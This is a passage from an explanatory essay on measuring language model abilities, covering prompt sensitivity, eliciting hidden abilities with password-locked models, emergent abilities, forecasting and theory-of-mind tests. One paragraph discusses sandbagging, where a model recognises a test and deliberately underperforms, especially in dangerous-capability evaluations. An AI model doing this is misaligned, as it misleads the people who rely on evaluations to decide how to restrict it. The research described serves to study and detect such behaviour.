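*State of What Art?* (2024) recommends using the average score across prompts to judge how robust a model is, and the score on the best prompt to choose a model for a product, since the developer can pick the prompt. Sclar and colleagues prefer to report a range of scores when comparing models. Giving every model the same prompt can still favour one of them, as the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 shows.

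A tester who tries several prompts should choose the best one on one set of items and measure its accuracy on another. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and each is tried on a different set of 100 items, the highest score will typically be about 87% by luck alone. When comparing models, the tester should also spend the same effort on finding a prompt for each.

### How hard to look before concluding that a model can't

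On lists of 30 words, GPT-4 was right 43.6% of the time when the list came before the question, but only 12.4% of the time when the question came first. A program that always answered 15 would have scored about 14%, so someone who saw only the question-first result could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4 was unable to count words in a list that long. Kelly and colleagues found something similar in the 12 best models they tested, using sets of four versions of the same question. In most of the sets where a model made any mistake (61% to 85%, depending on the model), it went wrong on only one version and got the other three right in all six runs. Failing one version of a question was therefore only weak evidence that a model would fail the others.

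Ball and colleagues decline to say whether GPT-4 can count, because its results vary too much with the phrasing. That is reasonable if "can count" means counting reliably however the question is worded. But their data clearly show that GPT-4 can count in lists of ten with at least one phrasing. It scored 96.6% when the list came first, while always guessing five would score about 25%.

Before accepting a negative result, a tester can try several ways to elicit the ability. Putting worked examples in the prompt greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic. Step-by-step reasoning can help as much, depending on the task. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of mathematical and symbolic sets that it got right every time rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. For sets about images, the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

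Tools can remove a difficulty. For example, one line of code can count the mangoes in a list of any length. Ball and colleagues reply that the model must still decide when to run code, and that this decision may also depend on the wording. Their reply matters for claims about how a chatbot will perform in everyday use, but it is weaker against the claim that a model can count when a developer has told it to use code.

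The most thorough method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works by building models whose abilities they already knew. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good performance without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs and answering multiple-choice questions.

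On the tasks that required long answers, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. One answer can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on a weaker model's answers recovered only part of the performance, however many the researchers used.

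Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training the locked model without showing it good answers, assuming that a tester could still recognise a correct solution. The model attempted problems, and they used reinforcement learning to make its successful attempts more likely. This recovered most of its ability to write code. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

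A tester who tried only ordinary prompts would have judged every one of these models to be much weaker than it was. A negative result is considerably stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model still fails after training on good answers. It is weaker evidence if the tester had only reinforcement learning and the model never succeeded, which is likely when the task is too hard for people to demonstrate. Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may also be harder to bring out. In a small-scale version of the experiment, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later.

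Too much help creates the opposite problem, since a long course of training can teach a model something it couldn't do before, and a prompt can supply the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, excluding prompts that provide the capability themselves. Their definition allows a prompt that asks for a professional translation from French, but not one that includes a French dictionary. A report that a model can't do something should therefore list what the testers tried. For long lists, the counting data show only that GPT-4 usually miscounted 40 words when it had to answer directly, without examples or tools.

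Tests of ability also assume that the model is trying to do well. Greenblatt and colleagues built their locked models partly because a future model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, so they could in principle behave differently during tests than in ordinary use. Recognising a test doesn't show that a model is holding back, and a model has no obvious reason to fail a counting task on purpose. Sandbagging is a greater concern when a high score would lead developers to restrict the model, as in tests of dangerous abilities. In those cases, a low score from prompting alone is particularly weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, and testers have more reason to train the model on good answers and test it again.

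## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Low scores can also mislead people about models that nobody has trained yet. Developers usually train several small models before paying for a large one, and they want to know what the large one will be able to do. The easy part to predict is its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. As models grow, their loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, which researchers have followed across a more than ten-million-fold range.

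Scores on particular tasks don't always improve steadily as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

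### Two curves with a jump

One of their examples is three-digit addition. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's researchers reported results for eight sizes of GPT-3, each tested on 2,000 problems with worked examples in the prompt:

| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 8.4 | 80.4 |

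The score rose by less than one percentage point over the first six models, which spanned a fiftyfold increase in size, and then by nearly 80 points over the last two steps.

Another example is MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. The versions of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla with 7.1 billion parameters scored about 25%. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the largest Gopher (280 billion parameters) scored 60.0% and the largest Chinchilla (70 billion) scored 67.6%.

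Both curves have few data points in the range where they rise. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion. A score could climb gradually over such a range and still look like a jump on a graph that shows only the two ends.

Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability requires a particular size. They noted that Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, did better than guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, had not. Models of the same size can also score very differently on the MMLU benchmark. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) lists scores of 26.2% for Falcon and 46.1% for LLaMA-2, each with 7 billion parameters.

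### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. They started from the smooth fall in loss, which means that the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right, which happens with probability

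p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the results are:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

This formula doesn't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single choice, but a cutoff in the scoring can. Suppose a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 45% to 55%. If the scoring counts only the most probable option, the result changes from wrong to right. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right one, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better).

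Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models grew. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually. However, they had access to only four model sizes, none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so their curves could hardly have revealed a bend in that range.

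OpenAI's figures for all eight sizes of GPT-3 suggest that its ability to add three-digit numbers did jump. If every answer had four digits, and the model got each digit right independently, the fourth root of its score would be the share of digits it got right. That share is 20% for the smallest model, 31% at 6.7 billion parameters, 54% at 13 billion and 95% at 175 billion. It rose 11 points over the first fiftyfold increase in size, then 23 points when the size doubled from 6.7 to 13 billion. This calculation is rough, since errors on different digits aren't independent, but it suggests that exact-match scoring explains only part of the jump.

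Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified there appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That would be weak evidence that the metrics caused the jumps if nearly all the tasks used those two metrics anyway. In a stronger test, Schaeffer's team took multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the models with the Brier score.

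Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but when they counted only photographs reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten digits also improved gradually with size, but their ability seemed to jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right. These experiments show that the scoring method can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models.

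Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved while the usual scores were still near chance. But when they tried scores that give partial credit on three tasks, those scores jumped too. Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that two scores of this kind, BLEU and a version of ROUGE, can also change sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly.

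### What a score of zero shows

The objection also concerns sample size. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5% has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of getting all 100 items on a test wrong, so a score of zero doesn't show that the ability is absent. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero correct out of n items rules out only true accuracies above about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 items and 0.15% for 2,000.

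Exact-match scoring makes this problem worse. A model that gets 70% of tokens right will get a ten-token answer entirely right only 2.8% of the time, so it will score zero on about one in eighteen tests of 100 items.

Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. OpenAI's addition results are mostly consistent with this. A program that always answered 999 would get about 2 of the 2,000 sums right. The smallest GPT-3 got 3, which is no evidence of ability, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18, which would almost never happen by luck. On a graph that runs from 0 to 100%, both scores look like zero.

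A chance-level score can also result from poor elicitation. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, GPT-2, with only 1.5 billion parameters, scored 32.4% after further training on multiple-choice questions. UnifiedQA, with 3 billion parameters, scored 43.7%.

Even a real failure at every available size is weak evidence that larger models will also fail. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance without that change.

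### Jumps that survive a change of score

For many purposes, exact match is the right score. Someone who needs a sum can't use an answer with only three of its four digits right. Edit distance can also be a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct answer is 1000, 999 is off by only one but shares no digits with it, while 9000 has just one wrong digit. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want.

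Some jumps also appear with smoother scores. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They tested the models on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, and scored them by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct answer and by the Brier score. All three scores improved abruptly once the loss fell below a certain level. The last two have no cutoff, so the scoring can't explain the jump. Loss may also help explain why two models of the same size can score so differently, since better training can lower it without adding parameters.

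Other jumps seem to come from compounding errors. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a test on which 19 models scored near zero up to a certain amount of training and then improved suddenly. The researchers fitted a trend to the accuracy of all but the top five models on each step of the problems. The trend correctly predicted the top five models' accuracy on every step except the last. In one part of the test the last step was a simple division, so the researchers suggest that the jump came from mistakes accumulating over the steps.

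*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that differs from both sides' accounts. At each size, the researchers trained models that differed only in their random starting parameters. Some learned a task and others failed it, with few in between. The probability of learning it rose gradually with size. Suppose that probability is 10%, 50% and 90% at three successive sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size will see a jump about nine times out of ten, but the size at which it appears will depend on luck. Scoring the models differently would not remove the jump, because each model really has either learned the task or failed to.

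This resembles the fixed-effect fallacy in the counting experiments, but with models instead of wordings. Testing one model on 2,000 items measures that model accurately but doesn't show how often other models of its size would succeed. Training many large models costs too much, so the researchers used small models, along with large ones that had some of their parameters reset. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirmed the effect of chance by using ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. The jumps came when a model learned which tokens to attend to for the task.

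### What people meant by "emergent"

Part of the dispute was about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two meanings. In the older one, an ability is emergent if nobody designed it, which is true of everything a neural network learns. In the newer one, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

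Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, and they infer from this that emergent abilities are unpredictable. This doesn't always follow, because a score can stay at chance while another measure, such as accuracy per token, indicates how it will change. Schaeffer and colleagues add sharpness and unpredictability to the definition. Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, whatever their size.

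Under Wei and colleagues' definition, GPT-3's ability to add is emergent if a model has an ability only when its score is high enough to be useful. It is not emergent if any score above chance is enough, because much smaller models already scored above chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability is still emergent if it jumps on one score and rises gradually on another. No experiment can answer that, because people who agree on both results can still disagree about what "emergent" means.

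Experiments settled some narrower questions. They showed that the same outputs can produce a jump or a gradual rise depending on how they are scored, and that some apparent zeros came from tests that were too small. But scoring doesn't explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appeared to be mirages. Their work left open whether anyone could predict an ability before training the model that would have it.

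### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers would especially like to predict dangerous abilities before they train a large model, and a smooth curve drawn after the model exists doesn't let them do that. Forecasting an exact-match score from p^L, where p is the per-token accuracy and L is the answer's length in tokens, requires extrapolating p, and a small error in p can cause a large error in the forecast.

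People's forecasts have also been wrong. In 2021, experts predicted an MMLU score of 63.4% for June 2023, but Chinchilla had passed that by March 2022.

Extrapolating from small models is hardest when they all score near zero, because many different curves fit the data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this, which is to give the models adjustable amounts of help. In one version, a stronger model with the worked solution in its prompt helps choose each token. The software multiplies the stronger model's scores for the possible next tokens by a hint level H and adds them to the tested model's scores, so at H = 0 there is no help. Accuracy rose smoothly with H even in models that scored almost nothing unaided, and more help had much the same effect as more training computation. The researchers therefore fitted a single formula to hint level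 and training computation, and used it to predict how larger models would score without help.

They tested this on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, using models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations. Unaided, these models solved at most 2% of the problems. A model trained with a thousand times as much computation scored 25.9%, and the formula's prediction was within 3 points of that. A standard curve fitted to the unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. In another case, the standard method used results from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict a score of nearly 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems for a model that actually scored 12%. A forecast using simpler hints, which showed the models part of the solution, was off by 3 points.

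These forecasts were much more accurate than earlier extrapolations, but van Adrichem and colleagues made them after the large models existed, and chose the form of the equation after examining results from the whole range of sizes. Chance in training affected these forecasts too. On GSM8K, the average error across nine forecasts was 3.3 points when they averaged several training runs at most sizes, and 10.2 points when they used one run at each size. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem.

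Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did record predictions before collecting the data, but for much smaller models and only after training had begun. One of the abilities was induction, continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, part of its attention mechanism has to learn to look back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 identically configured transformers and used the time when this part formed to forecast when each would learn induction. The forecasts put the 30 runs in almost exactly the right order, typically 975 training steps (about 15% of the run) before the ability appeared. A rule based on training loss ordered them equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

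Howe then tested the rule on an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. In each of ten runs where the model was unable to acquire the ability, the rule wrongly predicted that it would. A stricter rule that checked for more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Developers can't use either rule to anticipate an ability whose precursors nobody has identified.

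## False-belief stories as a test of theory of mind

In early 2023, theory of mind seemed to be another ability that had appeared as models grew. It is the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 stories of a kind psychologists use to test for it in children. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, similar to children of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, similar to six-year-olds.

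### The cat in the basket

In one of the stories, John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box, closes the box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. Where will he look? The right answer is the basket, because John doesn't know that Mark moved the cat.

Psychologists accept the answer as evidence because the child knows the cat is in the box and would choose the box if they considered only that fact. If John had watched Mark move the cat, the box would be correct, but the child could choose it without thinking about John. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) cite two requirements for a test of this kind. The other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and no simpler process should be able to produce the right answer.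 False-belief stories clearly meet the first requirement, and the dispute about language models is over whether they meet the second.

In the other main type of story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to predict what that person thinks is inside.

### Controls for a model that assumes everyone is wrong

A model could solve all these stories by assuming that the main character is always mistaken. After comments from reviewers, Kosinski added controls to rule this out. The revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), covers 11 models and 20 tasks of each type. The cat story had three controls, in which John's belief is true: he watches Mark move the cat, Mark phones to tell him where it is, or Mark puts it back in the basket after playing with it. Kosinski then swapped the containers in all four versions.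 After each of the eight resulting stories, he tested whether the model knew where the cat was and where John would look. A model had to get all 16 answers right to solve the task.

GPT-3.5, from November 2022, had solved 90% of the original tasks. It solved 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and only 20% with the controls. It therefore made a mistake on the controls for 16 of the 24 tasks that it still seemed to solve. GPT-4 dropped only from 95% to 75%, which is about the average for six-year-olds in an analysis that combined 178 studies.

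That comparison is rough, because studies of children usually have a more lenient pass mark. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each answer right would solve only 72% of the tasks. Kosinski's 95% confidence interval for GPT-4, from 66% to 84%, is also too narrow. The usual formula gives 62% to 88% for 40 independent tasks, and the reported interval has the width expected for 80.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the cat story one sentence at a time. When Mark moved the cat, GPT-4 changed its prediction of the cat's location to the box but still predicted that John would look in the basket.

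### Small changes that should have reversed the answer

Before Kosinski added his controls, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had tested GPT-3.5 on altered versions of two of the stories. He made small changes that should have led the model to a different answer. It usually gave the old one:

| Change to the story | Probability of the old answer |
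|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam, who finds the bag, can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

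The result for the transparent bag depended on the exact prompt. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, it assigned a probability of 58% to popcorn and 36% to chocolate. Ullman had at first reported that chocolate was more likely, an error he traced to an extra space in his prompt.

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers 100 questions from the times tables but can't multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised the tables, and a score of 99% would hide this. Kosinski replied that eight examples based on two of his 40 tasks can't show how often a model fails. He added that a model may fail the transparent versions because it doesn't understand transparency, which is different from not understanding minds.

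Kosinski is right about the rate, but Ullman's claim was about mechanism, and a few well-chosen failures can be good evidence for such a claim. GPT-3.5 solved only a fifth of the tasks with Kosinski's controls, which also supports Ullman's verdict on that model. Kosinski's point about transparency is harder to dismiss, and other researchers have tested it.

### Whether the transparent bag tests theory of mind

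Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step that GPT-4 was missing. They used 14 stories about transparent containers, made one small change at a time, and ran each version 20 times. GPT-4 answered correctly about 20% of the time on the unchanged stories, where guessing would give 50%. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. When the character looked at the container after reading the label, the score rose to 40%, and when she also recognised what was inside, it rose to 90%. When she recognised what the label said instead of what was inside, it was 27%.

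The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from work of this kind that many of the errors come from gaps in models' knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. This is only partly convincing, because working out what somebody recognises from what she looks at is itself a judgement about her mind. The sentence that helped most therefore gave models part of the inference that the test was meant to measure.

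Ullman had assumed that people would find his alterations trivial. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this with 757 people. The GPT models did poorly on the altered stories, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Some of Ullman's wording is ambiguous. In the story where Mark phones John, John believes him, but according to a later sentence, John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. Kosinski's version of the phone call has no such sentence, and GPT-4 answered it correctly every time.

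Altering a story can make it harder or less clear for everyone, and only a human baseline will reveal this. If people fail an item too, a model's failure on it can't show that the model lacks an ability that people have. Researchers also need to screen the human answers. Strachan and colleagues, for example, excluded 13 participants who seemed to have used a language model to write their answers or had not answered the questions.

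### Reluctance to commit on faux pas stories

The altered stories were a side study. In their main study, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five tests. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories", in which a character says something that isn't literally true and the test-taker has to explain why. These tests had 250 human participants, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats. The researchers also wrote new items for the four tests that were already public.

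The models and the people all scored close to 100% on the false-belief stories, so that test did not separate them. GPT-4 outscored people on irony, hints and strange stories but fell below them on faux pas, where GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. LLaMA2-70B was the weakest model overall, yet it outscored people on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test-taker must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer to that kind of question is always no in this test. The GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually replied that the story didn't provide enough information about what Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses claimed that the speaker did know.

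Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might think of the right explanation but be unable to rank it above the alternatives. Or it might identify the likeliest explanation but be too cautious to give it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to make things up. To test these, the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 got every item right, which favours the third explanation.

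However, every story in the test contained a faux pas, so a model that always attributed ignorance to the speaker would also score 100%. To test for this, the researchers wrote six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion ten years later, he has drinks with Amanda, who was in his English class. In the faux pas ending, she tells him she hopes the awkward poet from her class won't be there. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third ending, she asks if he still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is. A new group of 900 people each answered one item, and each model answered every item 15 times.

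Like people, GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral ending, and "knew" more often after the question about poetry. It was therefore using the story and not just choosing "didn't know" by default. It was also much more cautious than people, declining to choose in 42 of 90 answers after the neutral ending, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ significantly between the neutral ending and the one that implied knowledge. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, even when Amanda only asked where the bar was. Its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a bias towards attributing ignorance. The original test had therefore underestimated GPT-4's ability to infer what the speaker knew, and may have overestimated LLaMA2-70B's.

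### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 and LLaMA2 are now old, and De Haan and colleagues have tested newer models trained to reason step by step, including GPT-5 and Claude. They wrote new stories based on each of Ullman's alterations, in case the newer models had trained on the published ones, and also used other tests. Across the tests, these models handled changes in wording and content better than earlier models did. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, and see less evidence that they reason about minds in a new way.

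GPT-5 makes fewer errors than people do on ordinary false-belief stories. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked models how likely a character was to look in each container. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the place where the character believed the object was and almost nothing to its real location. In a 2007 study, adults who knew the real location thought the character was more likely to look there than adults who didn't know it, a bias called the curse of knowledge.

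A harder test is to have the model create beliefs in the characters. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six models 600 tasks in which they had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms until each character believed what the task required. For example, a task might require one character to hold a false belief about where another character thinks an object is. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. Its results varied more than the humans' did between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

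The human baseline was not quite comparable to the model results, because people worked with a click-and-drag display instead of text, and only those who passed two simple tasks could take part. None of these studies included the leading models of late 2026, so they probably understate what current models can do.

### Four kinds of evidence about validity

False-belief stories have construct validity if a high score on them shows theory of mind. Psychologists judge construct validity from several kinds of evidence, and some kinds support the stories more strongly than others.

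Content evidence concerns whether a test covers all the important parts of an ability. False-belief stories cover only a small part of theory of mind, leaving out emotions, hints and sarcasm. They can miss difficulties in people too. *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports that most adults with Asperger's syndrome pass even second-order stories, which test understanding of one person's belief about another's belief. Researchers therefore devised harder tests, including strange stories and faux pas. In one study, autistic people who had passed second-order stories still gave fewer correct explanations of the strange stories than control groups did. Strachan and colleagues' battery covers more of theory of mind than false-belief stories alone. So do the questions in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*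 (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), which involve longer chains of beliefs about beliefs. GPT-4 matched adults on these questions overall.

If scores on two tests are correlated, that is convergent evidence that the tests measure the same ability. Kosinski found a correlation of 0.98 between scores on the two types of false-belief story across his 11 models, and suggested that performance on both depended on a single ability. But several of the models scored zero on both types, and larger, newer models tend to do better on almost any test, so the correlation would be high even if the stories measured only general skill with language.

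Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not measure something other than its intended target. One established control replaces the belief with a photograph. Somebody photographs the cat in the basket, Mark moves the cat to the box, and the question is where the cat appears in the photograph. This story also involves an outdated record of the world, but the record isn't in anybody's mind. If a model did well on beliefs and badly on photographs, that would suggest an ability specific to reasoning about minds. Equally good results on both might only mean that the model is good at keeping track of outdated information. General language skill is harder to separate out, because in people it is correlated with theory of mind.

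Criterion evidence relates a test score to something people care about outside the test. In people, theory of mind is associated with taking part in family discussions. For a chatbot, a useful criterion might be whether it notices that a user is relying on outdated information. Slater and colleagues came closer to such a criterion by testing whether models that could answer questions about beliefs could also bring those beliefs about. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it only had to answer questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. Sonnet 4.5's score on the questions was therefore a poor guide to what it could do with the same knowledge.

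### Whether a test for children works for models

Kosinski had presented a dilemma: either models that pass these tests have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it in children either. Ullman rejects this, arguing that when people judge what is going on in someone's mind, they consider both the behaviour and the kind of process that probably produced it. Children encounter far less language than a model is trained on, and there are other reasons to think that their minds work like those of adults. A test can therefore be valid for children but not for machines.

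The test may also be harder for children than for models. To predict that John will look in the basket, a child has to set aside her own knowledge that the cat is in the box. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this may be no challenge for a model with no viewpoint of its own. If so, the stories test the ability to set aside one's own knowledge in children but not in models. GPT-5's freedom from the curse of knowledge fits that explanation.

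Models have trained on text that includes many false-belief stories and the research about them. Kosinski used new stories and argued that a model could not pass his controls by repeating remembered answers. He added that children, too, seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories about people with different beliefs. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, reply that a model might still recognise the pattern, so testers need radically different tasks, not just new names and objects. Strachan and colleagues concede that new items are a weak control for tests as regular as false-belief stories. Pang and colleagues also propose that a model has probably trained on such tests if it wrongly attributes a false belief to a character looking at a transparent container. But Pi and colleagues' results suggest that the model instead fails to infer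 that the character recognises what she sees.

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as success. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note that some researchers want models to match human behaviour, while others want them to match the computations behind it. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot will respond to a user's mistaken belief needs evidence only about its behaviour. Scores on false-belief stories can't by themselves establish that the chatbot reasons about beliefs as people do, because that is a claim about the computations behind its answers.

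### Better tests of broad abilities

Few benchmark designers collect all this evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% included a human baseline. These figures are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately.

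Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, four of which bear directly on false-belief stories:

- Define the ability precisely and measure its parts separately, which for theory of mind means reporting beliefs, hints and faux pas as separate scores.
- Test any other skill that the task requires. Before asking what Sam believes about the transparent bag, a tester should check that the model knows she can see the popcorn.
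- Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and vary the wording.
- When adapting an existing test, explain the changes and compare scores on the old and new versions.

In a Twitter thread, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) recommended dozens of items for each ability and dozens of observations of each item as "a bare minimum". He also recommended a range of prompts and a control condition. Kosinski had enough tasks by that standard, but Ullman altered only two. Strachan and colleagues tested each model in 15 sessions but had only seven false-belief scenarios, so their result may partly depend on those particular stories. Pi and colleagues ran 14 stories 20 times each, which is still fewer stories than Frank advises.

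More items would not solve the problem with Kosinski's correlation of 0.98, because larger models would still tend to do better on both types of story. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, addresses this problem with a statistical model he calls the "structured capabilities model". It assumes that a language model's size influences its capabilities, and that these determine its benchmark scores, apart from measurement error. When he fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that ignored measurement error. It also removed a dominant factor that had mostly reflected size. To apply it here, researchers would need results from many language models of known size, on several tests of theory of mind and on tests of other abilities. They could then check whether the theory of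 mind scores were still correlated after accounting for size. Kosinski's data are not enough, because they cover only 11 models and the size of GPT-4 is unknown.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants researchers to start with a nomological network, which is a theory of how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities. For theory of mind, researchers would first list the tasks that belong to it, such as recognizing false beliefs, irony and faux pas, and predict which other abilities should correlate with it and which should not. They would then build a benchmark for each task, test many models and check whether the scores correlate as predicted. A mismatch could mean that a benchmark is flawed or that the theory is wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. The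 network would probably come from human psychology, so it might need revision if abilities that go together in people turn out to be separate in models.

LLaMA2-70B did poorly on irony and hints but scored higher than people on faux pas. On any reasonable account of how these abilities are related, a model that is poor at the first two should also be poor at the third. Strachan and colleagues examined the test, as Freiesleben recommends, and found that the right answer was always "no".

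## Whether changing the numbers in school mathematics problems lowers scores

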